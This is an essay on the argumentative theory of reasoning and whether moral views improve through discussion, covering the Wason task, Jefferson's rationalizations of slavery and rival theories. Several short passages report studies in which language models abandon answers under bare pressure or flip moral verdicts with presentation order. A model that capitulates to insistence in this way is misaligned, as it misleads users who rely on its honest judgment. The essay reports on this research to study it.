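# The argumentative theory of reasoning and moral deliberation in groups and alone

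## The question and the terms needed to follow it

The argumentative theory of reasoning is a hypothesis in cognitive science about why humans reason. The traditional account, called the intellectualist view, goes back to Descartes and the ancient Greeks and holds that reasoning exists mainly to help individuals reach better beliefs and decisions. *Why do humans reason?* (2011), by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, argues instead that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade one another and judge one another's arguments. If this is right, people should reason rather badly alone and much better in discussion with someone who disagrees. Much of the evidence comes from puzzles with a known answer, and it is harder to say whether it carries over to moral questions.

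Ruth's brother wants to move their father, who is frail and lives alone, into a care home. Ruth thinks that would be wrong. Driving home, she tells herself that children owe their parents better than that, and that he would be lonely among strangers. By the time she parks, she has five or six reasons and no doubts. That evening a friend hears her out and says, "But he's lonely now. He sees nobody from Monday to Friday." It is a good objection because it turns one of Ruth's main reasons against her.

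Four things may happen next. Ruth may rationalize, dropping loneliness from her case and citing the cost of the home instead, because her view never really depended on loneliness and she will find another reason for it. She may correct her view, conceding that a home her father liked would do him no wrong. Her view may harden as she lies awake thinking of reply after reply, with no friend there to answer them, leaving her surer than she began. Or she may abandon her view under pressure, after the friend has told her heatedly, for the third time, that every sensible family does this.

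A questionnaire that recorded only Ruth's verdict before and after would show both correction and surrender as a change of mind, and both rationalizing and hardening as standing firm.

### Reasoning, intuition and the two halves of an argument

Psychologists use "reasoning" narrowly, to mean producing or weighing explicit reasons for a conclusion. Most of the mind's inferences don't involve such reasons. An intuition is a judgment that comes to mind without awareness of the steps that led to it. Ruth's sense that the move would be wrong was probably an intuition, formed well before the drive home. According to Mercier and Sperber, reasoning also depends on intuition, because we recognize a good argument intuitively. Their example is Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", which nearly everyone finds convincing although philosophers still dispute why.

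Myside bias is the tendency to find reasons for what one already believes. It is more often called confirmation bias, which is a little misleading, since people can be very good at looking for evidence against a claim when it is someone else's. Mercier and Sperber also distinguish it from ordinary trust in one's own memory. A man who looks for his keys in the pocket where he remembers putting them is not biased, because he is not reasoning. Ruth in the car shows myside bias because she is reasoning and all her reasons support the same side.

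Arguing involves production (making arguments of one's own) and evaluation (judging the arguments that others offer). Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), describes a couple choosing between two apartments. Martin, who wants the one in Brooklyn, produces an argument when he points out that his commute would be shorter. Sarah, who prefers Soho, evaluates it when she decides how much his commute should count. The theory predicts that people are biased and lazy at producing arguments but demanding and fairly objective at evaluating them. This is awkward to test because the two are hard to separate in a live conversation, where Sarah's natural response to an argument she dislikes is to produce one of her own.

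Ruth might change her mind through either reasons-responsive updating or capitulation. Reasons-responsive updating means changing a view because the reasons given are good, and keeping it when they are poor. Capitulation means changing a view because of insistence, status or social pressure, whatever the quality of the reasons. In principle, an experimenter can separate the two by varying the reasons and the pressure independently. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes such a design for language models. The model first answers a question, then receives either a pressure message, which disagrees and adds nothing ("I don't think that's right, are you sure?"), or an evidence message, which contains new and relevant information. Ideally, the model changes its answer in response to evidence but not to pressure. The first answer is needed because, as *Moral Sycophancy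 in Vision Language Models* (2026) explains, without a prior commitment there is nothing to measure a reversal against, and capitulation becomes hard to tell from uncertainty.

The two are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) lists the wordings its experimenters used to press models toward a wrong answer. Some simply assert the answer or declare total certainty, while others claim professional training or report that everyone else agrees. None offers a reason that bears on the question itself. Yet a real doctor's claim of expertise would be decent evidence on a medical question, and Mercier and Sperber count trust in a competent source as a legitimate reason for holding a belief. It is much less obvious who counts as an expert on a moral question.

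### The Wason selection task

The standard example of people reasoning badly alone is a puzzle that the English psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Later experiments rely heavily on it.

Four cards lie on a table. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible faces show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule to test is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four?

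The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The K is irrelevant because the rule covers only vowels. Turning over the 4, a tempting but wrong choice, cannot show that the rule is false, because the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant behind an even number.

Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. Mercier and Sperber put the usual success rate at around 10%. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) pooled 228 experiments, of which 104 used abstract rules like this one. In those, 39% of the answers were the equivalent of E and 4, 36% were E alone, and 19% were correct. The 19% overstates the success rate, because the percentages cover only four standard answers and exclude everyone who chose another combination. In one experiment with 351 participants, for which the paper gives the full breakdown, about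 6% chose the right pair.

People miss the 7 because the cards that the rule mentions catch their attention. Evans and Lynch found in 1973 that people still choose E and 4 when the rule has a "not" in it, so that no card with a vowel may have an even number on its back. This choice is now correct, since an even number behind the E or a vowel behind the 4 would break the new rule, but people haven't reasoned any better to reach it. The result casts doubt on the more obvious explanation, that people look for cards that would confirm the rule. On Mercier and Sperber's reading, myside bias comes in one step later, when people use reasoning to justify their choice of E and 4 instead of checking it.

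A later and fuller version of the same meta-analysis conflicts with that last step. Its abstract, which Khemlani (2018) reproduces in *50 years of the selection task*, attributes the choice of matching cards to intuition and the search for counterexamples to deliberation. On that account, reasoning helps people avoid the error when they use it. Ragni and colleagues counted at least 15 theories of the task and called the number embarrassing for their field, which is a reason to be wary of anyone, including Mercier and Sperber, who treats the cause of the error as settled.

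It is clearer that the failure is not simply a lack of ability. When the rule concerns permission, for example that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, the correct choice rises to 64% of the standard answers. Motivation also helps. Mercier and Sperber cite a study in which participants tested a stereotype about a group. Those who belonged to the group and faced an unflattering stereotype, and so wanted the rule to be false, gave more than 50% correct answers, while all other participants stayed under 20%. People also do far better on the task in groups than alone.

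The puzzle is useful because its answer is demonstrable. Someone who has seen why the 7 matters can explain it to the others, and an experimenter can count how many people solved the puzzle.

### Measuring improvement without an answer key

A participant who switches from E and 4 to E and 7 has improved, but if Ruth switches from "it would be wrong" to "it would be all right", we can so far say only that she has changed her mind. Mercier and Sperber concede this difficulty in *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, a chapter of their later book *The Enigma of Reason*. They point out that if there were a clear moral benchmark, there would be no reason to argue. Agreement cannot serve as the benchmark either, because it may result from pressure and groups often don't reach it. In a chapter of the collection *Moral Inferences*, Mercier and three colleagues report that a strong argument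 can change people's minds on a moral issue, but that groups discussing a moral dilemma do not consistently converge.

So researchers use substitutes. Mercier and Sperber use adult consensus to judge children's answers. The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget told children about two boys and asked which was naughtier. John, called to dinner, opens a door and knocks over a tray he could not have known was behind it, breaking six cups. David breaks one cup while climbing up to get some sweets when his mother is out. When Patrick Leman and Gerard Duveen repeated this, most nine-year-olds said John. But when pairs of children who disagreed talked it over, they were five times more likely to end up blaming David. Hardly any adult would say John was naughtier, so it seems fair to call this progress.

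The method works only where adults already agree, and they have agreed on terrible things. The same chapter discusses at length Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that all men are created equal and kept nearly two hundred slaves. The Virginia planters around him agreed that there was nothing to correct.

Consistency is a more modest test. A researcher checks whether someone gives the same verdict on cases that differ in no morally relevant way, or on a single case with the options in reverse order. If the verdict changes, something that should not have mattered influenced at least one of the answers, and the researcher can know this without knowing which answer is right. A consistent verdict proves much less, because people can make their views more coherent by making them worse. Jefferson's professed belief in equality contradicted his slaveholding, and he dealt with the contradiction by arguing,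 in his *Notes on the State of Virginia*, that Black people were inferior in body and mind.

Research on language models has run into the same gap. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) treats verdicts that flip with the order of presentation as evidence about consistency only. It tests validity separately, by checking whether a model's judgment withstands a user's slanted premises and whether the model picks the accepted moral of a fable. According to its subtitle, training on moral argument made models "decisive but pliable". (The accepted moral of a fable is, of course, adult consensus again.)

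Another approach is to give people better information and see how their views change. Suppose Ruth believed that care homes sedate most of their residents, and then learned that her father's would not. If her objection depended on that belief and disappears with it, her view has improved in at least that respect. This approach cannot settle disagreements that remain once everybody has the same facts, and people who trust different experts will not always agree on what the facts are. In practice, experiments in which citizens meet to discuss policy often give them briefing material too, so a shift in opinion might come from the reading. Mercier cites work that separates the two and finds that discussion has an additional effect.

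The last substitute, sensitivity to argument quality, is closest to the argumentative theory. Researchers give some people a strong argument and others a weak one for the same conclusion, and test whether the strong one is more persuasive. In Petty and Cacioppo's classic 1979 study, the conclusion was that final-year students should sit a comprehensive exam. The strong arguments included data showing that graduate schools preferred applicants who had passed one. One weak argument quoted a graduate student who thought undergraduates should take such exams because graduate students had to. Among students whom the exam would affect, the strong arguments were much more persuasive than the weak ones.

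This test does not require knowing which conclusion is correct, but it does require a way to tell good arguments from poor ones. According to one commentary published with Mercier and Sperber's article, the one printed just before Weber and Johnson's *Query theory*, the evidence from this study is completely circular, because the experimenters had no principled basis for sorting the arguments and had merely pretested them. This objection does not apply to experiments that define an argument's strength independently, by logic or probability theory. Mercier reports that people respond sensibly in those experiments too. For instance, they discount an appeal to authority when the authority has a conflict of interest. An independent standard is harder to find for moral arguments. Political arguments tend to work better when they appeal to the audience's core values, so the arguments that pretest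 as strong may well be the ones that suit the audience.

Standing firm is ambiguous in the same way. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues asked people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret and with contraception. Most condemned it and gave nine reasons on average, and most kept their verdict after the interviewer rebutted every reason. Mercier and Sperber judge this apparent failure to respond to reasons less harshly. They argue that an intuition isn't irrational just because it is hard to put into words, and that a person who relies on experts may reasonably assume they could answer an argument she cannot.

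### Why the question arises for AI

Wason always tested people one at a time and, according to Nautilus, rejected testing them in groups. Researchers studying moral judgment in language models have mostly done the same. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes most of that work as static, single-turn evaluation, and Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that it focuses on predicting verdicts at the expense of moral reasoning. But people use these systems in conversation, where they push back, repeat themselves and sometimes give good reasons.

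The format of a conversation alone can affect a language model's answers. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of healthcare decisions, models choosing between two patients opted for random allocation 83% of the time when all the questions came in one chat session, and 64% when each came separately. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), which used factual questions, reports that models changed 4–11% of their answers when asked only "Are you sure?" So when a model revises a moral view during a conversation, it may have responded to a reason, as Ruth does when she sees her friend's point, or it may only have yielded to pressure.

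## The argumentative theory and what it says about morality

Ruth's friend could have just said the care home was a good idea. Ruth trusts her, but probably not enough to give up a firm conviction on her word alone. So the friend gave a reason, and chose one that Ruth already half accepted. Mercier and Sperber think exchanges like this explain why people can reason.

Mercier and Sperber claim that the main biological function of reasoning is argument. A function of a trait is an effect that helps explain why the trait evolved and persisted, and a trait may have several. People both run and walk on their feet, for example, but walking counts as the main function because we put the whole sole on the ground, which suits walking better. Mercier and Sperber accept that reasoning sometimes helps a person correct a mistake or cope with something new, but they doubt that these occasional benefits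 explain why humans have such a demanding ability.

### Why it would pay to give reasons

Communication lasts only if it benefits both sides, because listeners or speakers who gained nothing would stop taking part. Speakers who profit by misleading others therefore endanger it. Some animals avoid this problem by using signals that are hard to fake. A stag's antlers are good evidence of strength because a weak stag could not spare the resources to grow them. Human speech has very few signals like this. Someone who says "I am not mute" proves it by speaking, but a claim that there is honey in the next valley is no evidence of honey, since it is just as easy to say when it is false.

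Listeners therefore need what Mercier and Sperber call epistemic vigilance, the checks people apply to what others tell them to avoid being misled. One check is to judge how competent and well-meaning the speaker is. Three-year-olds already consider competence to some extent, and children learn to distrust ill-intentioned speakers in stages between three and six. The other check is to compare the message with what one already believes. If the two conflict, the listener can reject the message, revise her trust in the speaker, or revise her old belief.

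Rejecting a claim is safe, but a listener who relied on trust alone would reject a great deal of true information. Mercier and Sperber remark that few readers, if any, would accept the conclusions of their article on trust. The speaker loses too. Mercier asks us to imagine two ancestors who cannot reason. When they disagree, they have no way to resolve it, so they don't do what they might have done together.

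A speaker in this position can try to raise the listener's trust, for instance by mentioning that she is a doctor. If she has no such authority, she can offer an argument, which means finding premises the listener already believes and showing that accepting her conclusion is more consistent with them than rejecting it. In an example from Mercier, Sarah is about to take subway line A, and Martin wants her to take line B. "No, take line B" might not persuade her, but "Line A wasn't working this morning" probably will. Sarah still has to trust Martin about the breakdown, but she needs less trust than she would to follow his advice without a reason. Ruth's friend needed even less trust from her, because Ruth already knew how seldom her father saw anyone.

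On this account, speakers and listeners both gain from argument. Speakers who can produce arguments get more of their messages accepted, and listeners who can assess arguments accept useful messages they would otherwise have refused. As listeners get better at spotting weak arguments, speakers need stronger ones, and as arguments get subtler, listeners benefit more from assessing them carefully. Mercier and Sperber describe this as a kind of arms race, at least in some cultures.

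None of this requires speakers to be honest. A speaker will argue for whatever she benefits from others believing, and may hope that nobody notices the weak step. Arguments are still worth hearing, on average, because listeners check them. Readers have often missed the listener's role in the theory. Even Jonathan Haidt, who greatly admired the article, told a seminar that evolution designed reasoning "to help us win arguments." Mercier and Sperber replied to similar readings that reasoning evolved partly so that people would change their minds for good reasons. They admitted that they had given more space to how people produce arguments, and attributed this to the state of the literature.

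### What the theory predicts

If arguments are for convincing other people, there is little point in looking for ones that help the other side. The theory therefore predicts that people will show a strong myside bias when they produce arguments. It also predicts that they will be lazy, offering the first decent argument that occurs to them without trying to foresee every reply.

Mercier argues that this laziness is efficient. When Martin says that his commute from Brooklyn would be shorter, Sarah may reply that hers would be longer. Martin can then point out that she goes to work only twice a week, while he goes every weekday. He could have prepared this answer in advance, but Sarah might instead have said that she has had the longer commute for years, that the new one would take her through a rough part of the city, or that she would be travelling at rush hour. Waiting to see which objection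 she raises takes less effort than preparing an answer to each.

Evaluation should work differently, because a listener can be misled by accepting bad arguments or stay ignorant by rejecting good ones. She should be demanding, but objective enough to recognize a strong argument that goes against her own view or comes from someone she distrusts. Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Replies to Critics*, compare this to a mathematical proof, which convinces competent readers just as well if a scoundrel wrote it. They don't expect people always to admit that an argument has convinced them. An employee may praise the boss's foolish reasoning, and a loyal party member may loudly reject a criticism that privately bothers her. This makes the prediction harder to test, since experimenters usually have to rely on what people are willing to report.

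These predictions imply that people should reason best when they disagree and can answer one another, because they then spend the most time judging arguments that are not their own. In an interview with the online magazine ProSocial World (2018), the two authors said that people remain biased and lazy when producing arguments, even in groups that solve a problem, and credited the groups' success to how people evaluate arguments. The members must also share some interest in the outcome. Sarah and Martin both have to live in the apartment they choose, so each has a reason to listen.

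The theory also predicts that people will drift toward options that are easy to defend, because they reason to justify themselves to others. For example, when two devices cost the same, shoppers find it hard to justify buying the one with fewer features. They often buy the one with more, then find it complicated and enjoy it less.

### How a bias can help a group and harm a person alone

Mercier and Sperber reject the intellectualist view that myside bias is simply a defect. They think it does harm mainly when people reason alone or with others who agree with them, and that it saves work when people really disagree.

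Suppose three partners are choosing among three sites for a shop. Each could study all three sites and list the points for and against each. Or each could argue for the site she prefers and let the other partners criticize her case. The second method takes less effort. It may also produce better arguments, since the partner who wants the shop near the station is probably the one who knows that area. Mercier and Sperber call this an efficient division of cognitive labour. It works if the partners disagree, all want the shop to succeed, and accept better arguments when they hear them. If they were as biased in evaluating arguments as in producing them, each would keep repeating her own case.

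The strength of the bias matters too. *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, published in *Philosophy of Science*, used network models of a community and found that moderate bias often improved what the group learned, while a stronger bias could hurt it. A plausible reason is that someone has to keep defending an unpopular idea long enough for others to test it properly, but must eventually be able to drop it. Models like these can show that a bias might help a group, but not whether real people have the helpful amount.

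Someone who reasons alone has nobody to challenge her arguments. Mercier gives the example of someone who quarrels with a partner, then broods alone and finds one reason after another why the partner was entirely to blame. A neutral friend might have pointed out that the partner was right about something.

There is experimental evidence that thinking alone can have this effect. In a 1973 experiment that Mercier and Sperber describe, Sadler and Tesser played people a recording of someone who sounded either very pleasant or very unpleasant. Some participants then thought about the speaker, while others did a distracting task. Those who thought about the speaker ended up with more extreme opinions, in both directions, although they had learned nothing new.

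In another set of experiments, Peter Ditto and his colleagues invented a medical test in which participants put saliva on a strip of paper, and told them that the result indicated an unhealthy enzyme deficiency. People who wanted to reject the result listed more events in their medical history that might have distorted it. They looked for grounds to doubt the bad news, whereas they might have just ignored it if wishing alone decided what they believed. Mercier and Sperber think that such people are preparing to answer a future challenge, and may retreat to a weaker claim if they find no good defence. This explanation is harder to establish than the bias itself, because someone who only wanted to reassure herself would probably behave the same way.

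### Changes between the article and the book

Many psychologists divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. They usually say that System 2 exists to correct System 1's errors. In 2011 Mercier and Sperber still called their own account a dual-process approach, but it was unusual in holding that reasoning itself rests on intuition, as with Descartes's argument. By *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they had given up the division. They now treat reason as one specialized kind of intuitive inference among many, whose subject matter is reasons. It seems more general than the others only because people can give reasons about anything.

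If the argumentative theory is right, Ruth has no separate, impartial faculty that can inspect her moral intuitions. When she asks herself whether loneliness is a good reason to keep her father at home, she answers with another intuition, this one about reasons.

The book also gives reason a second function, justification. People use reasons to defend what they have done or thought as well as to convince others of something new. "He would be lonely among strangers" may justify Ruth's refusal in her brother's eyes, or persuade him to refuse as well. Mercier and Sperber see no clear boundary between the two uses. They also think that the reasons people give for a judgment usually played no part in producing it. They call the combined view interactionist.

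The addition makes the theory more realistic, since people often want approval more than agreement. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because nearly any reason one person gives another counts as either an argument or a justification.

### Objections to the evolutionary argument

The idea of an efficient division of labour may suggest that reasoning evolved because it was good for groups. That would require group selection, in which a trait spreads because groups that have it do better than groups that don't. Biologists dispute how often this happens. Jean-Louis Dessalles, in a commentary on the 2011 article, interpreted it as claiming that reasoning serves to improve a group's shared knowledge.

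Mercier and Sperber replied that reasoning serves the social interests of individuals. Someone who argues well gets her way more often, and someone who judges arguments well is fooled less often. They added that most arguments are about things like who forgot to close the door, or whether to walk or take the bus. People very rarely reason to improve the law or invent a technique. The group may benefit when they do, but that is no reason to think the ability to reason evolved through group selection.

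I find no gap in this reply as far as group selection goes, but it does change the explanation of myside bias.

The bias must have benefited individuals who wanted to persuade others, so the benefit to the group is a fortunate result and not the cause of the bias.

Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, objects that Mercier and Sperber never adequately argued that getting other people to believe whatever you already believe is advantageous, and he argues that it isn't. If Martin is wrong about a factual matter, such as line A, he gains nothing by persuading Sarah, and if they are travelling together they will both be late. Persuading her about the apartment does benefit him, because he wants to live in Brooklyn. So the theory explains a bias toward one's interests more easily than a bias toward one's existing beliefs. Its defenders could reply that the two often coincide,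 or that people who need to act together gain from agreeing, but the reply would also have to cover cases like the subway.

A second objection is that the account is a "just-so story", a tale about the distant past that nobody can check. Mercier and Sperber concede that there can hardly be archaeological evidence of early humans arguing, although anthropologists have often watched people argue in small traditional societies. Their evidence comes instead from how reasoning works now. Mercier compares this to working out what a tool is for. If you suppose a hammer is for driving screws, you can try it, see that it works badly, and drop the idea.

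The comparison shows that a claim about function can fail a test. It is less helpful in choosing among the claims that pass, since a hammer works well on nails, tent pegs and walnuts. Details of how people argue sometimes help with that choice. Dessalles and another commentator, Keith Frankish, suggested that people might have evolved to argue to show off their intelligence. Mercier and Sperber answered that people trying to impress would look for impressive arguments, whereas people mostly use the first passable one that comes to mind.

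Not all of the theory's predictions were made in advance. Mercier says that the theory began with the finding that people reason badly, and that he and Sperber had mostly reviewed existing studies. Psychologists had documented myside bias long before anyone derived it from the need to persuade. Explaining known facts can support a theory, but being right about disputed ones supports it more. The disputed claim here is that people judge challenges to their own views objectively. Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that many of their colleagues reject this claim, and say that evidence of a deep bias against such challenges would count against their theory.

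They say their case would also be weakened by findings that myside bias occurs throughout the mind and not just in reasoning, or that some other function explains it better. Critics have argued for both. Michel and Peters, in *Confirmation bias without rhyme or reason*, argue that there is evidence of the bias outside reasoning, and that this undermines the theory's main support. The philosopher Uwe Peters (2020), in *What Is the Function of Confirmation Bias?*, criticizes three recent attempts to explain the bias as an adaptation and offers one of his own.

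The way people reason today might also reflect a use that reasoning acquired later. Frankish and the psychologist Jonathan Evans proposed that reasoning first evolved for argument and that individuals then began to use it in their own thinking. Mercier and Sperber don't rule this out, but they maintain that the apparent failings of reasoning make most sense if argument is still its main function. Two other commentators, Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran, suggested that solitary reasoning takes the form of a dialogue even though it serves the individual. Mercier and Sperber replied that a programmer who wanted a machine to reason by itself would have no obvious reason to make it argue with itself, and that the reasoning programs of the time typically didn't. The inner dialogue therefore seems to them a sign that reasoning evolved for arguing with others.

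A reader can reject the evolutionary story and still accept that people reason better in discussion. The advice that Ruth should talk to someone who disagrees with her depends on experiments with living people.

### Jefferson's reasons

*What good is moral reasoning?* (Mercier, 2011) applied the theory to morality. Many psychologists thought that intuition produces most moral judgments and that reasoning supplies justifications afterwards, or even excuses for doing wrong. Mercier agreed that people tend to reason this way when alone. But he argued that they should also be able to evaluate other people's moral arguments, and that groups can therefore reach better moral judgments. Mercier and Sperber expect people to be "somewhat receptive" to moral arguments and to judge them by their own moral intuitions. This cautious prediction is compatible with the later finding that groups discussing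 a moral dilemma don't consistently agree.

*Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics* uses Thomas Jefferson's defence of slavery as its main example of solitary reasoning. Jefferson inherited a plantation with its slaves, and presumably the usual attitudes of a slave owner, and adopted the ideals of the Enlightenment only later. In the *Notes*, before turning to race, he objected to emancipation on political grounds, arguing that it would end in a war of extermination. He could have stopped there, but he added a catalogue of Black people's supposed defects, beginning with the colour of their skin. Parts of it contradict each other. He claimed that Black people seemed to need less sleep, since they would sit up until midnight for the slightest amusement, and also that they were naturally disposed to sleep.

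Jefferson wrote as a biased and lazy producer of reasons would. Everything in his catalogue supports the same side, and any hostile reader could have caught the contradiction about sleep. His intelligence made things worse by helping him find more arguments. Those arguments also did harm by helping to inspire the racist pseudo-science of the American school of anthropology.

The example is limited as evidence. The chapter acknowledges that reconstructing a dead man's thinking is speculative, and that nobody can tell whether Jefferson rejected immediate emancipation because he feared a race war or because of his racist beliefs. It is also hard to call him a solitary reasoner, since he was writing for readers. Some of his contemporaries reached the opposite conclusion. According to the chapter, Washington freed his slaves and provided for them in his will, and Franklin freed his during his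 lifetime. Jefferson's wealth depended on his conclusion, and the people he enslaved, who had the strongest objections, had no voice in the discussion. According to the theory, argument works when the parties share an interest in the answer, which Jefferson and the people he enslaved did not.

In the chapter, Washington and Franklin illustrate the limits of rationalization, as does a 1970s experiment in which Melvin Snyder and his colleagues asked students to rate old comedies. A partition divided the room. On each side, someone working for the experimenters sat in front of a television, next to an empty chair. One of these two people wore metal braces. When the televisions showed different kinds of comedy, students tended to choose whichever kind let them sit away from the person with the braces. When both showed the same film, students could no longer use the comedy as an excuse, and far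 fewer avoided the person. Apparently many of them were willing to act on the prejudice only if they could give another reason for their choice.

### Refusing to yield to an argument one cannot answer

In *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, Mercier and Sperber defend Haidt's stubborn interviewees on the grounds that some intuitions are hard to put into words and that, when people lack an answer, the experts they rely on may have one.

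The first might apply to Ruth, who may have noticed over many years how her father behaves in unfamiliar places without being able to say exactly what she has noticed. If her friend rebuts every reason she gives, the friend has rebutted only the reasons Ruth could state.

The chapter illustrates the appeal to experts with Moana, who tries to persuade his friend Teiki that climate change is a hoax. The two rely on different experts. Moana may well produce arguments that Teiki cannot refute on the spot, since Teiki doesn't know in detail why his experts believe what they do. Teiki keeps his view anyway, which seems reasonable, because without deferring to experts people would be lost on most questions outside their own experience. The chapter concludes that people who trust different authorities may quite rationally go on disagreeing.

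But the defence applies to Moana as well as Teiki, and Moana is wrong. It shows that someone who won't yield is not necessarily irrational, but whether he is likely to be right depends on whether his authorities deserve his trust. On the climate, Teiki can at least point to a record of measurements. A Virginia planter could have pointed to his church, since Christianity had sanctioned slavery for most of its history, and assumed that some theologian could answer the Quakers.

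The paper acknowledges that it is better to ask for clarity and be willing to revise one's ideas in light of evidence and dissent, but adds that nobody has time to do this for every topic. That is true, but it leaves open which topics deserve the effort, and whether slavery is permissible is surely one of them.

They also think that opinions about incest are unusually hard to change. Opinions about how the police should deal with neighbourhood crime, or how badly a sitcom character treated his girlfriend, don't mark people as friend or foe in the same way, so arguments should have more effect on them. When people who disagree mainly want to get things right, argument should improve their views.

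This makes the theory difficult to test on any one conversation, because it allows a reasonable person either to accept a strong moral argument or to resist it. Similarly, with puzzles, Mercier and Sperber admit that a group may fail because the member with the right answer cannot explain it, and that they need extra assumptions to account for such cases. They say it would be a serious problem for the theory if such failures were more common than successes. For moral arguments, testing whether people respond to the quality of an argument is more informative than looking at a single conversation, because the test can show an effect even if most people never change their minds.

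## Rival views of what reasoning is for

Suppose Ruth had no friend to visit that evening and thought about her father for another hour instead. Mercier and Sperber would expect her to find more reasons for the view she already held. Some of their critics think she might well have noticed on her own that he was already lonely. Others think no argument, hers or a friend's, would have moved her unless it stirred a new feeling. These expectations come from different ideas of what reasoning is for.

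### Reasoning for the individual thinker

Intellectualists, who thought that moral judgments come from reasoning, dominated moral psychology for much of the twentieth century. Pérez Zafrilla (2016), in *Is Deliberative Democracy an adaptive political theory?*, names Jean Piaget, Lawrence Kohlberg and Elliot Turiel among them. In Piaget's story of the broken cups, older children base blame on intentions because they have worked out that intentions matter more than the damage done. Kohlberg extended this account to adults. He gave people dilemmas and scored their reasons, regardless of their verdicts. In the best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. Worrying about prison counted as less mature than respecting the law, and respecting the law as less mature than weighing a life against property. Kohlberg thought that people move up this scale in a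 fixed order, as they run into problems that their old way of reasoning can't handle. If so, someone who reasons more should end up with better moral views, whether they reason alone or in a group.

Mercier and Sperber can explain at least some of this progress differently, since they think children learn from failed attempts at persuasion. If saying "Because I want it" doesn't get a girl her brother's toy, she eventually stops saying it. Piaget might not have objected to this explanation, since Mercier and Sperber's replies to critics list him among the earlier writers who stressed the social side of reason.

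Jonathan Evans's view, that reasoning evolved for argument and individuals later used it for reflection and planning, is harder to refute. In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* (2011), he describes this change as exaptation, in which a trait that evolved for one use acquires another, as when feathers that probably kept dinosaurs warm were later used for flight. Mercier and Sperber had objected that coping with novelty and anticipating the future are what learning in general is for. Evans replies that the kind of learning we share with other animals only lets us repeat what has worked before, which is of little help with a new problem. His example is nuclear weapons. Politicians have traditionally used their most powerful weapons on their enemies, but they have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, presumably because they can imagine the result.

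Evans also points out that some people are much better at this than others. Those with higher general intelligence and a larger working memory do better on unfamiliar problems, and so do those who tend to reflect before trusting their first thought. An intellectualist would expect this. It is less clear that the advantage extends to moral questions, where a clever person may simply find more arguments for her own side, as Jefferson did.

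Even the Wason task gives the intellectualist view some support. Evans agrees that people mostly use reasoning there to justify cards they have picked by intuition, as he and Wason proposed in the 1970s, but he cites later evidence that people sometimes decide against a card they can't justify. Looking for justifications can therefore help people catch a mistake even when they reason alone. Mercier and Sperber would count this among the occasional benefits of reasoning.

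Another commentator on the 2011 article, Wim De Neys, argued that people try to be logical even when they have nobody to argue with. When a conclusion is believable but doesn't follow from the premises, people take longer to respond, and brain areas that detect conflict become active even in those who get the answer wrong. These findings suggest that people notice something is wrong, but they may notice it intuitively, which would also fit Mercier and Sperber's theory.

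Intellectualists can also point to science, surely the most impressive product of reasoning. Sperber, in *The Function of Reason*, answers that scientific achievements belong to many minds working over generations. He adds that some scientists were luckier than others in the ideas they hit upon, and then used reason to defend them. This answer works well for physics, but less well for someone working out alone whether he can afford to retire.

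Evans is least convincing on evolution. He argues that no Darwinian need could have driven the development of human reflective thought, because other animals would then have developed it too, so it was probably an accident. But natural selection can produce a trait in only one lineage, as it did with the elephant's trunk.

In *Reasoning as deliberative in function but dialogic in structure and origin*, Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran adopt the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that solitary reasoning is internalized conversation. They also see a tension in Mercier and Sperber's account. If skilled arguers want support for their views rather than the truth, discussion should make them quicker to justify their views but no more willing to change them. Yet people in groups do change their minds, and often find the right answer.

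Mercier and Sperber's account of the listener largely answers this, since people in a discussion evaluate arguments as well as produce them. But the Vygotskian view also explains why changing one's mind in private can feel much like losing an argument, a resemblance that Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran think Mercier and Sperber must treat as incidental. It also suggests that practice at arguing with others should make people better at reasoning alone. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran concede that myside bias fits the argumentative theory better, because someone who only wants to find out whether an idea is true has no good reason to look mainly for evidence in its favour.

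In another of the 2011 commentaries, John Fox, who designs decision software for medicine, describes programs quite like a solitary arguing machine. Mercier and Sperber had thought a programmer would have no obvious reason to build one. Fox's early programs used logic and probability, with promising results, but they kept no record of why they had reached a conclusion and so could not reassess it. His later ones list arguments for and against each diagnosis or treatment and then weigh them. Fox doesn't claim that people think this way, but his experience suggests that arguments are useful even to a reasoner with nobody to persuade.

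### Other social purposes

The philosopher Andy Norman agrees with Mercier and Sperber that reasoning is social. But according to Stimmel's *Picking Sides* (2016), he thinks it evolved to align people's mental states both with the world and with one another, because groups that hunted together needed a shared outlook.

Norman's idea helps answer Dogramaci's objection that people gain nothing by spreading their own factual mistakes. Two hunters who set off for different valleys may both come home hungry, so each gains from agreeing on a valley even before they know who is right. It still matters which valley they choose, so their reasons have to fit the facts too.

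If Norman is right, people who must act together should agree more after talking, even when nobody has produced a clearly better argument. Under the argumentative theory, listeners should change their minds only when they hear a good enough reason. But Norman has more trouble explaining stubbornness, because a hunter who wants agreement can get it just as quickly by giving way. His answer seems to be that each of us wants "to get others to think like us". That is plausible when the hunters' interests differ, but it brings his view very close to the argumentative theory, which he set out to extend.

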